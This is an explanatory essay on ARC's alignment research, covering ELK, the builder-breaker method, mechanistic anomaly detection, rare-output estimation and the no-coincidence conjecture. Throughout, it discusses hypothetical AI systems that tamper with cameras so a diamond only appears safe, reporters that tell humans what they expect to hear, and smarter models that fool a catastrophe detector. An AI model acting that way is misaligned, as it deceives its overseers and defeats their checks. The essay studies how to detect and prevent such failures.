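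The other move applies when a proposal relies on people's judgement. After the contest, someone asked whether people could train several reporters and examine them to pick out the honest one. The reply was that ARC would basically declare victory if a person could look at two reporters and tell which was the direct translator. The counterexample was a person who "doesn't think of anything clever" and falls back on the existing proposals, each of which already has a counterexample.

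The breaker's objection that people won't think of anything clever is best read as a demand for detail, though it is also plausible as a prediction. "Have people work out which reporter is honest" comes close to restating ELK, and the breaker is pointing out that the proposal omits the step that would solve it. A builder who explains how people would tell can usually turn the explanation into a training penalty, which gives the breaker something specific to attack. Until the builder does so, a rejection on this ground is not evidence that a good test doesn't exist.

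The rule against hoping for cleverness applies only to builders, who can't assume that somebody will think of a way to recognise the honest reporter. Anyone who treats an unbroken proposal as safe is still assuming that the breakers would have thought of any failure story that would defeat it.

Objections about efficiency seemed to one participant to be another move of this kind. ARC had rejected the idea of forcing an AI to use human concepts because unrestricted training might find a better predictor. The participant asked why the same objection didn't defeat every later strategy, since they all push the reporter away from a human simulator, which needs little compute, and towards a translator, which needs much more. The answer was that it matters whether the predictor or the reporter becomes less efficient. Suppose the predictor takes 100 units of compute to train and the reporter takes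 10. Doubling the reporter's compute raises the total from 110 to 120, or about 9%, while there may be no limit to what a predictor loses by reasoning in human terms. The objection therefore applies only to some strategies, and a builder can design one that avoids it.

### Ruling out the alternatives

Philosophers of science have long argued about whether anyone can establish a claim by ruling out its rivals. Eliminative induction supports a claim by removing reasons to doubt it, as when a doctor grows confident in a diagnosis by excluding the other illnesses that would explain the symptoms. Konstantinou (2022), in *Kyle Stanford, “The Problem of Unconceived Alternatives”*, defines the wider category, eliminative inference, as drawing a conclusion by excluding all its competitors, and adds that such inferences are used throughout science. The exhaustion rule works the same way, with failure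 stories as the reasons for doubt.

A short calculation shows where the method is weak. Let $s$ be the probability that a proposal works, $\ell$ the probability that it fails in at least one way on the players' list, and $u$ the probability that it fails only in ways nobody has listed, so that $s + \ell + u = 1$. If good arguments then rule out everything on the list,

$$P(\text{works} \mid \text{listed failures ruled out}) = \frac{s}{s+u}.$$

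With $s = 0.3$, $\ell = 0.6$ and $u = 0.1$, the answer is 75%. With $s = 0.3$, $\ell = 0.4$ and $u = 0.3$, it is 50%. In both cases the players did all they could with their list. The results differ because of $u$, which can't be learned by refuting listed stories.

The physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem had the same worry about physics. Konstantinou quotes him asking, "Shall we ever dare to assert that no other hypothesis is imaginable?" Kyle Stanford, a philosopher of science, developed the worry into a historical argument he calls the problem of unconceived alternatives. Physicists once had excellent evidence for Newton's theory of gravity, but none of them had thought of Einstein's. *Conceiving the Inconceivable* (Buonocore, Margoni and Pero, 2023) explains that the acceptance of a later theory is evidence that earlier scientists had missed at least one reasonable alternative. Stanford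 thinks this has happened often enough that we should expect it of today's theories too. Elimination is reliable only when people can think of all the serious candidates, and on his reading of the history, they often can't.

Critics have replied that one scientist's failure to think of an alternative doesn't mean science as a whole will miss it. *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives* (2011) examines two answers to this criticism and finds both lacking. It also argues that Stanford hasn't given evidence that the theories scientists accept now, or will accept later, probably have plausible rivals that nobody has conceived.

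The criticism has less force against a small research group. Three people wrote the ELK report, and even counting the contest entrants, far fewer people have seriously attacked these proposals than have tested a major theory in physics. Opening the search to outsiders was the right remedy, but a limited one.

Builder-breaker research also has a small historical record. Christiano had come to see imitative generalization as a plausible answer to the main remaining limitation of iterated amplification, and later found a failure story for it. This looks like one of Stanford's cases, but a weak one, because Christiano was still looking for a failure story and hadn't declared the proposal a success. A record of proposals that passed a hard search and later failed would matter most, but none exists because no proposal has passed.

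Stanford's own response is instrumentalism, which means using the best theories without literally believing them. *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* warns that if everyone accepted an obligation to do this, it could disrupt science, partly because it is unclear where the problem of unconceived alternatives applies. Instrumentalism also offers little protection for alignment. A physicist can use Newton's theory to aim a rocket and keep an open mind about gravity, because people have tested the theory in those conditions. But a developer who uses an alignment method on an AI beyond human understanding is relying on it in conditions nobody has tested, whatever the developer believes.

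Builders have one advantage over physicists because they can change the thing they are studying. If the possible failures of one proposal are too varied to cover, the builder can look for another whose failures are easier to reason about, even if it might perform somewhat worse.

### Estimating what is missing

If nobody can list the missing stories, statistics might still show how much is missing. The Good–Turing estimate, which goes back to Alan Turing's wartime codebreaking and which his colleague I. J. Good published in 1953, addresses a similar problem. Suppose someone draws items at random from a collection whose kinds they don't know in advance. If they have drawn $N$ items, and $n_1$ kinds have turned up exactly once, then

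$$P(\text{next item is a new kind}) \approx \frac{n_1}{N}.$$

To see why, imagine that breakers have told 40 failure stories, 5 of them one of a kind. Take one story out and ask whether it would have been new to someone who had heard only the other 39. It would have been new only if no other story is of its kind. Doing this for each story in turn gives a new kind 5 times out of 40, so the estimated chance that the next story is of a new kind is

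$$\frac{5}{40} = 12.5\%.$$

At that rate, about one new kind should turn up in the next eight stories, which would be a good reason to keep looking. The estimate doesn't determine how many kinds remain. A 12.5% chance could come from one fairly common kind that hasn't appeared yet, or from thousands of very rare ones.

The result also depends on how the players sort the stories:

| How the players sort the same 40 stories | Kinds seen once | Estimated chance of a new kind |
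|---|---|---|
| Into two broad genres, with several stories in each | 0 | 0% |
| Into families with a common mechanism | 5 | 12.5% |
| Counting every variation as its own kind | 40 | 100% |

A player can group failure stories into broad genres to justify stopping, or count every variation separately to justify continuing. Botanists face a similar problem when counting species, but they can use an existing classification, which players lack.

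The formula also assumes that stories are drawn independently from a collection that stays the same. Breakers' stories aren't independent, because breakers read each other's work and try to say something different. A story that repeats a known objection earns no credit, so its author may never write it down, and the record will contain too many stories that appear only once. This raises the estimate. Breakers who have all studied the same report may keep returning to its examples, which lowers the estimate. The collection also changes, because the builder revises the proposal after each defeat and the next story is about a different version.

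Even if breakers behaved like random draws, the formula would have a deeper problem. It estimates how likely people are to think of a new kind of story, so a story that is very hard to think of adds almost nothing to that probability, however likely the failure is to happen. The transistor fact that no human knows would have a Good–Turing weight of about zero until somebody discovered it.

The contest proposals converged more than the Alignment Research Center had expected, and about 90% of them fell into families. The remaining 10% or so isn't a reliable estimate of the chance that the next entry would have been new, because the entries outside the families weren't necessarily one of a kind. The entries also weren't independent, since every entrant had to answer the same published counterexamples.

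More importantly, the convergence among proposals suggests that builders who start from the same report soon run short of new strategies, not that breakers run short of objections. If anything, similar proposals give breakers practice against a narrow range of targets, and a really new strategy might reveal kinds of failure that nobody has needed to describe. ARC's remark that several submissions contained perspectives, tricks or counterexamples new to it is more relevant evidence. It suggests that ARC's own search had missed some failure stories, though the remark includes no count.

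A fairer test would give the same precise proposal to breakers who couldn't see each other's stories. The organisers would agree beforehand on what counts as a distinct kind of failure story, and they would record every repeat. They could then estimate the chance that one more breaker with a similar background would raise a new kind. The estimate wouldn't cover stories that only a different sort of breaker would tell.

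## Does reducing the problem count as success?

Since 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) has mostly worked on smaller problems that might help with ELK. Solving one of them could bring researchers closer to a training method with no plausible failure story, though it wouldn't produce one. How much closer depends on how the smaller problem connects to ELK.

Computer scientists have a strict version of this connection, called a reduction. One problem reduces to another if anybody who could solve the second could use the solution to solve the first, without much extra work. For example, multiplication reduces to squaring:

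$$ab = \frac{(a+b)^2 - a^2 - b^2}{2}$$

A machine that can square, add, subtract and halve can therefore multiply any two numbers. To multiply 7 by 5, it computes 12² − 7² − 5² = 70 and halves the result to get 35. The formula proves that squaring is enough, because it works for every pair of numbers and takes few steps. This isn't obvious in advance, since squaring is only the special case of multiplication where the two numbers are equal.

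The formula doesn't help someone who can't square numbers, though. It's also sometimes possible to solve a problem without solving the one it was reduced to. Finding the largest number in a list reduces to sorting the list, but if sorting took too much computation, you could still find the largest number by reading through the list once.

### ARC's diagram

Jacob Hilton's *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* (2024) diagrams ARC's chain of problems. Intent alignment is at one end, followed by ELK and alignment robustness. A system has alignment robustness if it keeps trying to do what its operators want even when its inputs are unlike those in training. Both ELK and alignment robustness depend on further problems, ending with the search for heuristic explanations, which are arguments about why a network behaves as it does.

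An arrow in the diagram means that solving one problem "should help solve another", a weaker claim than a reduction. Hilton adds that in some places researchers need to solve every subproblem, while in others solving any one is enough. If two subproblems each have an independent 30% chance of being solved, the chance of solving enough for the main problem is 51% if either will do and 9% if both are needed.

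The table grades the main links. "Argued" means ARC gives reasons why a solution to the smaller problem might be enough. "Sketched" means ARC describes how it would use a solution but leaves an important step open. "Hoped for" means ARC has little more than an expectation.

| Smaller problem | Larger problem | Grade | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELK | Alignment | Argued | A goal to give the AI, and cases where the predictor doesn't know the truth |
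| Ontology identification | ELK | Hoped for | The rest of ELK |
| Telling mechanisms apart | ELK | Sketched | A definition of "distinct mechanisms" |
| Finding heuristic explanations | Telling mechanisms apart | Hoped for | A precise conjecture |
| Estimating rare outputs | Alignment robustness | Sketched | A reliable way to recognise a catastrophe |
| Matching random sampling | Estimating rare outputs | Hoped for | Evidence of much better results on trained networks |

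Christiano and colleagues argue that ELK is linked to alignment. They think honest answers to even the narrowest questions, such as whether the diamond is still in the room, may be enough to define an acceptable goal for a very powerful AI.

Somebody would still have to turn the answers into a goal. Michael Winer of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) lists "something to align to" as a separate ingredient of ARC's plan. He means a mathematically defined function that scores a model's outputs, or the states of the world they lead to. He considers this the most neglected part of the agenda.

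Ontology identification is a special case of ELK, but nobody knows how to turn a solution to it into a solution to ELK as a whole. It could account for as little as 5% of the remaining difficulty, the lower figure in Christiano and colleagues' "50% or 5%". Some difficulties might also be part of neither ontology identification nor learned optimization, so two teams could each solve one of those problems and still end up with a dishonest reporter.

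### Telling mechanisms apart

In late 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) turned to an approach that doesn't require anyone to translate the predictor's concepts. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* uses the vault example again to explain the problem of distinguishing cases where the model predicts that the diamond will stay in the vault from cases where it predicts that the diamond will only appear to stay. The predicted video is normally coherent because the cameras show a real room, but after tampering it is coherent because somebody designed a convincing fake.

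Mechanistic anomaly detection is meant to exploit this difference. Researchers would find an explanation for why the model predicts good videos in ordinary cases. For each new plan, they would check whether the same explanation accounts for the prediction, and treat the plan as suspicious if it doesn't. They wouldn't need to know what kind of tampering to look for. But a harmless new way of protecting the diamond might also look abnormal, and one ARC researcher has listed such false alarms among the objections that worry them most.

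The approach also assumes that people can efficiently tell different mechanisms apart. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* tests this assumption with an example from number theory. The Fermat test checks whether a number $n$ is prime by picking a smaller number $a$ and checking whether $a^n$ leaves remainder $a$ when divided by $n$. Every prime passes, but 561 also passes for every $a$, even though it equals 3 × 11 × 17. It passes because subtracting one from each of its prime factors gives 2, 10 and 16, which all divide 560. So a number can pass because it is prime or because of a set of coincidences, just as a video can look good because the diamond is safe or because someone hacked the camera.

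A better test can easily tell these cases apart. Dividing $2^{280}$ by 561 leaves a remainder of 1. If 561 were prime, dividing $2^{140}$ by it would have to leave 1 or 560, but it leaves 67, so 561 is not prime. ARC worries that gradient descent might find something like the Fermat test when nobody has a way to find the better one. Mathematicians were in that position until the 1970s.

ARC had no example of two clearly distinct mechanisms that no known method could tell apart. Even so, the post gives only "maybe a 20% chance" that some precise version of the claim is both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering.

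The example also shows that solving ELK would not guarantee alignment. A predictor that had learned only the equivalent of the Fermat test wouldn't know whether the diamond was safe or the camera was showing a false image. Since ELK only requires reporting what a model knows, a reporter could meet the definition perfectly while the AI carried out a disastrous plan. The Alignment Research Center acknowledges this and says that people should try to prevent such a failure whatever they call it. Its fallbacks include making sensors so hard to fool that doing the job properly is easier than fooling them.

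Experiments so far give the method limited support. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) found detectors that worked well on some tasks, but none that worked across all the models and tasks they tried. By 2026, Winer described the method as optional and mostly set aside for now. He wrote that nobody had turned it into a well-defined conjecture and that he couldn't begin to explain how it would work, though many of his colleagues were still optimistic.

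### Explanations that nobody has to read

Comparing the reasons behind two predictions requires some account of what a reason is. ARC wants to use heuristic explanations, which are weaker than proofs and can change when someone points out something they left out. These explanations could be as large as the network they explain, because an algorithm would use them and people wouldn't have to understand them.

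The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives a simple example. Suppose a model causes a catastrophe only if three conditions all hold, each has a one-in-a-million chance, and the structure of the model shows that they are independent. Then

$$P(\text{catastrophe}) \approx (10^{-6})^3 = 10^{-18}.$$

Estimating the probability that all three conditions hold by running the model on random inputs would take about $10^{18}$ attempts. Estimating each condition's probability separately takes about three million in total. The second method relies entirely on the claim that the conditions are independent, which is the explanation here. If the conditions tend to occur together, the estimate could be far too low.

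*Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), divides ARC's plan for ELK into three challenges: defining explanations, finding them, and checking whether a particular behaviour happens because of one. ARC expected significant progress on defining and checking within six months. It named finding explanations as the main technical risk because it had no simple argument that this was feasible.

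Christiano still sees it much the same way. In *Returning to ARC*, he describes the plan as two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that explaining a phenomenon isn't much harder than finding it, so that gradient descent could find explanations for the behaviour it produces. He puts that at less than 50-50. He is convinced that alignment would be transformed if both were true, but says this shouldn't be at all obvious to other people.

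### Rare outputs and random sampling

The other route from explanations to alignment is low probability estimation, estimating how often a model would do something very rare. ARC's plan to train a model against its estimated chance of catastrophe depends on these estimates, because developers can't wait for a catastrophe to appear in testing.

Estimating the probability of a rare behaviour can work even when searching for an input that triggers it fails. Suppose a model does harm only when a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input beyond recovery, outputs one particular 256-bit string. Nobody could feasibly find an input that produces that string, but you can estimate the probability of harm as $2^{-256}$ by treating the output as random.

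*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compared the two approaches on small language models. One searched for inputs that led to the rare output. The other, inspired by heuristic explanations, fitted a probability distribution to the model's internal activations and extrapolated from it. Both did better than random sampling, but searching for inputs did best. So ARC's idea worked to some extent, but the case for preferring it to searching for inputs rests on examples like the hash function.

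In 2025, ARC set itself a clearer target, the matching sampling principle. Roughly, an algorithm that reasons from a network's structure should estimate the network's average output at least as well as random sampling does in the same time. Researchers can test this by running both methods on the same network and comparing their errors.

Matching sampling wouldn't be enough for rare catastrophes, though. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is one in a billion and there is time for a million samples. The typical error from sampling is about

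$$\sqrt{\frac{10^{-9}}{10^{6}}} \approx 3 \times 10^{-8},$$

or roughly 30 times the probability itself. An estimator that only equalled this would be useless. The Alignment Research Center expects that an estimator able to match sampling on every network would do far better on trained ones, because they have more structure to exploit. That is a reasonable expectation, but the link depends on it.

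ARC's clearest results are for networks with random weights. Its algorithm starts with the known distribution of the inputs and computes averages, variances and more complicated correlations one layer at a time. In 2025, ARC had a sketch of a proof and experiments in which the algorithm competed with sampling. ARC had also made substantial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer, where training changes only the final set of weights.

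A network with random weights has no learned structure, so its explanation is blank. The results show that ARC can estimate well when there is nothing to explain, but they hardly test Christiano's riskier bet. Trained networks are a more relevant test, but even tiny ones are hard. ARC's *AlgZoo* offers trained models with 8 to 1,408 parameters as challenging test cases. Winer says that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of finding structure and using it to improve an estimate, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

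The chain contains one reduction in the strict sense. A universal Turing machine is a simple theoretical computer that can run any program. Any network can be rewritten as a program for this machine, and the program is longer by only a fixed amount, so an estimator that worked for all such programs would work for every kind of network. Like squaring, this special case covers the whole problem. But the reduction only connects two versions of the sampling problem and doesn't connect sampling to alignment.

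That connection also needs a catastrophe detector, a system that decides whether an output is catastrophic. ARC suggests building one from existing AI models that investigate each output carefully. It admits that a smarter model could fool the detector, but it mostly sets this problem aside, though it believes its research can deal with it. This looks a lot like the SmartVault problem that ELK was meant to solve, because the detector has to recognise a disaster designed to look fine.

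### Matolcsi's objections

David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he had become very sceptical of its agenda. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), he gives the ambitious version of the agenda roughly no chance of success, and says that his colleagues usually gave it 10–20%. He compares the work to building a bridge across the Atlantic, with one team laying bricks in Liverpool and another laying the road in New York. The first team represents the study of tiny networks, and the second represents planning how to use explanations when nobody knows what those explanations will look like.

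Matolcsi's biggest worry is about facts that have no explanation inside the network. GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama" because the two words appeared together in its training data, so an explanation of GPT-2 has to take the pattern as given. But an explanation that can take facts as given might also assume that a model behaves well whenever people ask it to, and that could hide deception. Matolcsi noticed that ARC often postponed its hardest questions until it could deal with these "empirical regularities". If he is right, the chain of reductions was partly moving the difficulty into a problem that nobody was working on.

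He also asks how to determine where a search for explanations should stop. A model might have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without having learned that gravity explains both. If the search were rewarded for connecting these facts, it could waste its budget rediscovering Newton's physics before it reached anything about deception.

An ARC researcher first replied that the strongest case for the agenda rested on a more limited goal, developing a theory of heuristic arguments that people could convincingly apply to neural networks. Detecting anomalies and estimating rare outputs would then mainly be ways to test the theory. After further discussion, the researcher conceded that any realistic use in alignment would involve empirical regularities, because developers train the models that matter on real data.

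In 2026, a researcher who had returned to ARC gave a bolder reply, saying that ARC now aims to explain everything about a purely computational system. For example, ARC should be able to predict how much less often a model wins at chess after losing its queen, and to do so more accurately than by playing out the games. ARC also no longer plans to choose which parts of a network to explain. One explanation about as large as the network should cover all the learned structure, and the estimator would handle unimportant details by computing for longer.

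ARC would prefer the simplest facts about the outside world that account for the model's performance. It takes few words to state that "Obama" follows "Barack", but the claim that a particular model always behaves well is about as complicated as the model itself, so ARC would have no reason to assume it when looking for simple facts. This is a good answer in principle, but ARC can't test it until it can explain networks in purely computational settings. The researcher also accepted that the changes make the agenda look more ambitious and "shift the difficulty to the earlier steps". Matolcsi replied that he was no longer close enough to the work to engage with the update.

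They agreed on one limit. Suppose the vault's AI builds a second AI to guard the diamond. If the second AI is competent and wants the cameras to show a diamond, that explains a good video whether or not the diamond is there. The ARC researcher replied that the agenda includes no promise to align every system that an aligned AI might go on to build.

### Do the parts separate?

Another critic, a reader of Hilton's overview, liked ARC's work on heuristic arguments but saw only vague reasons for the diagram to make everything else depend on it. The reader pointed out that someone with a favourite theory of cellular automata could draw a similar diagram in which all of physics depends on that theory. Hilton called this probably the best critique of the agenda he had read since ARC began the work. He was comfortable defending a mathematical approach to explanation in general, but thought ARC had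 focused too much on one specific version. He wanted ARC to look for concrete cases that would either convince outsiders or change its researchers' minds.

A commenter on Demski's post about the builder-breaker game argues more broadly that nobody has yet found a lasting way to divide alignment into even two parts that people can work on almost independently. Most large human projects depend on such divisions. ARC's history fits this claim fairly well, since the problem of recognising a well-disguised disaster reappears as the problem of building a catastrophe detector. A clean division may still exist, and mathematicians took a long time to find some of their most useful reductions.

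### What a reduction earns

Breakers could attack the claim that solving a smaller problem is enough to solve a larger one, just as they attack a training method. They would look for a plausible situation where someone has solved the smaller problem and the larger one remains. The predictor that doesn't know whether the camera footage is accurate is a counterexample to the claim that solving ELK is enough for alignment. A builder could repair the claim by adding an assumption, such as that the sensors are very hard to fool, and the breaker could then attack that assumption.

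Until the links between the reduced problem and the original one are established, the main gain for the Alignment Research Center (ARC) is a more precise question. In 2021, players of the builder-breaker game had to judge whether training would plausibly produce a human simulator. ARC can now run a public contest to improve its estimates for random networks, and the entrants don't need to agree about what is plausible.

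ARC has also recorded which approaches didn't work or were set aside, and why. Hilton says ARC no longer pursues most of the approaches in the ELK report. Another group could save years by reading ARC's reasons, and could return to an approach if the reasons against it no longer applied. If explanations turn out to be too hard to find, ARC's current approach won't work, but that won't show that ELK is impossible, because there may be a way to solve it without them.

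None of this counts as success under the exhaustion rule. Even with a complete solution to the sampling problem, each of the nine strategies in the ELK report would still fail on its counterexample. ARC would still have to describe a training method that used the solution, and the search for failure stories would start again with that method.

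## Can a formal conjecture replace the judgement?

Making a question precise has settled arguments about plausibility before. Christiano's main example is cryptography, where definitions such as semantic security replaced the early stories. He adds that very few people take his approach to alignment, so it isn't clear that they have been unusually slow to find a definition of their own.

### What a definition did for cryptography

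Suppose a company sends its broker one encrypted word a day, either "buy" or "sell". An eavesdropper who can't decrypt the messages may still notice that today's is identical to yesterday's. People used to decide whether this counted as breaking the code by how much the example worried them.

Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali proposed semantic security in 1982. Roughly, an encryption scheme is semantically secure if an attacker who sees an encrypted message can feasibly work out almost nothing about its contents that they couldn't have worked out without it. Cryptographers usually test this with an equivalent game:

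1. The attacker chooses two messages of the same length.
2. Somebody tosses a coin to pick one, encrypts it, and hands over the result.
3. The attacker guesses which message it was.

The scheme is secure if, for every attacker with a feasible amount of computation,

$$P(\text{correct guess}) \le \tfrac{1}{2} + \text{a negligible amount},$$

where "negligible" means that the amount shrinks faster than one over any fixed power of the key's length. An attacker who can guess right 51% of the time however long the key is has broken the scheme, and nobody needs to decide whether the attack is plausible.

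The definition immediately ruled out any public-key scheme that always encrypts the same message the same way. Anyone can encrypt a message with a public-key scheme, so the attacker can encrypt both candidates and see which one matches. The definition also made it possible to prove something about attacks nobody had thought of. Goldwasser and Micali showed that anybody who won the game against their scheme could also solve a problem in number theory that mathematicians believed to be hard. Builders of alignment proposals have no similar argument that they could use to answer every failure story at once.

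Cryptographers still needed judgment, but they used it in different places. They had to believe that the number theory problem was hard. They also had to decide whether the game resembled the real threat. For example, the game doesn't cover an attacker who measures how long decryption takes. Christiano notes that cryptographers sometimes go back to informal stories when they need a new definition.

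Alignment has no accepted counterpart to this game. A version for ELK would need a precise definition of what a model knows, which the ELK report leaves to human judgment. ARC has instead tried to formalise what counts as an explanation of a computation, because its current plan depends on finding such explanations.

### Assuming independence until someone objects

When people can't calculate the chance that two things are both true, they often multiply the separate chances. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, propose turning this habit into a formal method. If you know the averages of $X$ and $Y$ but nothing about how they are related, you estimate

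$$\mathbb{E}[XY] \approx \mathbb{E}[X]\,\mathbb{E}[Y],$$

and revise the estimate if somebody points out a connection.

A small circuit shows how the revisions work. (It has the same starting estimate and true value as an example in their paper.) Toss three coins and record each as 1 for heads or 0 for tails. Then calculate the following:

- $D$ is 1 if the first and third coins differ.
- $A$ is 1 if $D$ is 1 and at least one of the first two coins is 1.
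- $B$ is 1 if $D$ is 1 and at least one of the last two coins is 1.
- The output is 1 if exactly one of $A$ and $B$ is 1.

$D$ is 1 half the time, and at least one of two coins is 1 three-quarters of the time, so $A$ and $B$ each get a probability of 3/8. If you treat them as independent, the output is 1 with probability

$$2 \times \tfrac{3}{8} \times \tfrac{5}{8} = \tfrac{30}{64} \approx 47\%.$$

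The true figure is 25%. Two arguments are enough to get there:

| What people have pointed out | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 47% |
| $A$ and $B$ both depend on $D$ | 19% |
| Also, $A$ and $B$ can't both be 0 when $D$ is 1 | 25% |

After the first argument, you treat $A$ and $B$ as independent only when $D$ is 1. This overshoots, and the second argument corrects it.

Christiano and colleagues want an algorithm that can do this for any quantity and any set of arguments. They call it a heuristic estimator. A proof checker reaches no verdict until it has a valid proof, whereas a heuristic estimator always produces a best guess. They ask for six properties:

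- The estimate for a known constant is that constant.
- The estimate for a sum is the sum of the estimates.
- If somebody proves that a quantity can't be negative, a matching argument keeps its estimate from being negative.
- Irrelevant arguments change nothing.
- Repeating or reordering arguments changes nothing.
- If the arguments give no reason to think that $X$ and $Y$ are related, the estimate for $XY$ is the product of their estimates.

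The three researchers knew of no estimator with all six properties, although these sound modest. For example, one simple estimator takes the midpoint between the highest and lowest values anybody has proved possible. If nobody can prove anything about two bits $A$ and $B$, this estimator gives each of their four combinations a probability of one half. These probabilities add up to 2, but they should add up to 1 because exactly one combination must be true. The researchers' own best candidate for circuits sometimes produced probabilities below zero or above one.

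Two of the six properties are also still informal. Somebody has to say what makes an argument irrelevant and what counts as a reason to think two quantities are related.

Christiano and colleagues explain why they can't add a seventh property, that every valid argument brings the estimate closer to the truth. Suppose you are estimating the sum of three unknown numbers, each either +1 or −1, and you start at zero. A proof that the first number is +1 moves your estimate to 1. If the other two are both −1, the true sum is −1, so a valid proof has made your estimate worse. Somebody who chooses which valid arguments to show the estimator can usually mislead it. A builder could do this by presenting only the arguments in favour of a proposal, so people would still need a breaker to look for arguments against it.

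An estimate can also assign probability 1 to something false. If you treat "$x$ is prime" and "$x+1$ is prime" as independent, you should expect infinitely many such pairs, with probability 1. But one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so the only pair is 2 and 3. The estimate included the effect of chance but left out this connection between the two statements. A proposal that has passed the exhaustion rule could likewise fail because of a connection that nobody has noticed.

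### The no-coincidence conjecture

The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed that apparently outrageous coincidences in mathematics always have a reason. If the digit 3 made up 11% of the digits of π instead of 10%, he would expect there to be an explanation, even if nobody could prove it. ARC needs something like this to be true of neural networks, because it hopes to explain their behaviour in full.

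The Alignment Research Center worked out a precise version in 2023 and published it in 2025 as *A computational no-coincidence principle*. The paper concerns reversible circuits, which pass bits through simple gates that can each be undone, so different inputs always give different outputs.

Let $C$ be a reversible circuit that turns $3n$ bits into $3n$ bits. Let $P(C)$ be the property that no input ending in $n$ zeros gives an output ending in $n$ zeros. The conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time verification algorithm $V$, which receives $C$ and an advice string $\pi$, such that:

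- Whenever $C$ has property $P$, some advice string makes $V$ output 1, and the length of that string is polynomial in the size of $C$.
- If somebody picks a reversible circuit at random, there is a 99% chance that it has no such string.

"Polynomial" means the running time or length grows no faster than some fixed power of the size. The advice string serves as the explanation, and $V$ checks it.

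Suppose $n$ is 10, so the circuit has 30 bits. There are $2^{20}$, or about a million, inputs that end in ten zeros. If the circuit behaves like a random shuffle, each of their outputs has a 1 in 1,024 chance of ending in ten zeros too. You would expect about 1,024 hits, and the chance of getting none is

$$\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{1024}\right)^{2^{20}} \approx e^{-1024} \approx 10^{-445}.$$

For general $n$, the chance is about $e^{-2^n}$.

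The simplest circuit with the property flips every bit, so an input that ends in ten zeros gives an output that ends in ten ones. This explanation is short, and anyone can check it by looking at the gates. ARC conjectures that every circuit with the property has some explanation that $V$ could check, though it might be far too complicated for a person to follow.

#### How surprising is surprising enough?

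Several readers of *A computational no-coincidence principle* objected that many mathematical facts are true for no particular reason. If you run an arbitrary simple program and find that it stops after exactly 100 steps, there may be no better explanation than the run itself.

Hilton replied that you have to compare how unlikely the fact is with how many facts you could have picked. Ten bits can specify one of about 1,000 possibilities. If each has a 1% chance of being true, about ten will be, and nobody should expect a reason for those. ARC intends the principle to cover coincidences so unlikely that you wouldn't expect even one among all the available circuits.

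By that standard, $n = 10$ is too small. ARC's recipe for a random circuit uses $n^2$ layers of $n$ gates, and each gate can be any of 40,320 types. With $n = 10$, there are 1,000 gates and more than $10^{4600}$ possible designs, so a property with a $10^{-445}$ chance would turn up in many of them by luck. With $n = 20$, the chance falls to about $10^{-455{,}000}$, while there are fewer than $10^{70{,}000}$ designs. The argument that there must be a reason for the property therefore works only for larger circuits. This is consistent with the conjecture, which concerns how things grow with $n$.

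ARC has also looked at small circuits chosen at random from those with the property. According to Neyman, the structure responsible for the property was obvious in each. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because structure is hard to miss in a circuit with few gates.

#### What the verifier is allowed to get wrong

A single input is enough to show that a circuit lacks property $P$, but there may be no short proof that a circuit has it. A quick way to decide whether circuits have $P$ would also settle many other hard questions. For any logical formula on $n$ bits, you can build a reversible circuit that leaves its input alone when the first $n$ bits satisfy the formula and flips the last $n$ bits otherwise. An input ending in $n$ zeros keeps them only if its first $n$ bits satisfy the formula, so the circuit has $P$ exactly when the formula can't be satisfied.

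If the 99% in the conjecture were 100%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. Every true claim of the form "no input does this" would then have a short proof, for any property that is quick to check on a single input. Most complexity theorists and ARC's researchers think this is false. The 1% allowance makes verification much easier, because the verifier can accept a circuit that merely looks suspiciously unusual.

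ARC gives an example of such a mistake. Suppose a circuit leaves its first $n$ bits unchanged and shuffles the rest with no visible pattern. With $n = 10$, only 1,024 different cases now matter, each with a 1 in 1,024 chance of a hit, so about 37% of these circuits have the property by luck. The verifier has to accept all of those, but the only structure anyone can point out is that the first ten bits stay the same. The other 63% share that structure, so the verifier will accept them too.

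So even a correct verifier can accept an explanation for a circuit that doesn't have property $P$. This matters for safety because $P$ resembles the claim people would like to make about an AI. If inputs ending in zeros stand for the situations the AI will face, and outputs ending in zeros stand for catastrophes, then $P$ means that the AI never causes a catastrophe. An accepted explanation would show that the AI has the kind of structure that could make it safe, but people would still have to find out whether it was safe.

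### Versions that failed

ARC reached this statement by a process much like the builder-breaker game. One researcher proposes a formal version of the idea, and another looks for a reason it would be true or false that has nothing to do with explanations.

ARC first considered the principle for counts of triangles in random networks of points and lines. It turned out to be true there, but for a fairly uninteresting reason, and the same happened with larger polygons. ARC then moved to circuits and considered the property that a circuit outputs 1 on every input. Many natural kinds of random circuit give the same output on almost every input, so this property isn't surprising. A verifier could also ignore the advice, run the circuit on a few inputs, and accept if every output was 1.

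The next version used circuits that turn $2n$ bits into $n$ bits and never output all zeros. Testing a few inputs no longer works, because a circuit may output all zeros too rarely for it to show up in a small sample. But random circuits of this type still don't behave like random functions, so ARC switched to reversible circuits.

Even the choice of gates matters. A reader pointed out that Toffoli gates, which flip one bit when two others are both 1, leave an all-zero input unchanged. A circuit made only of these gates can therefore never have the property, so a verifier that rejected everything would satisfy the conjecture. ARC's recipe avoids this because it allows every reversible gate on three bits.

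ARC accepts that somebody may find another trick that makes the current version of the conjecture trivial, and says it would then revise the statement. That is reasonable, but it means people still judge whether a result counts. If somebody proved the conjecture with a clever verifier that revealed nothing about structure, ARC would conclude that it had written down the wrong conjecture.

### Where the conjecture stands in 2026

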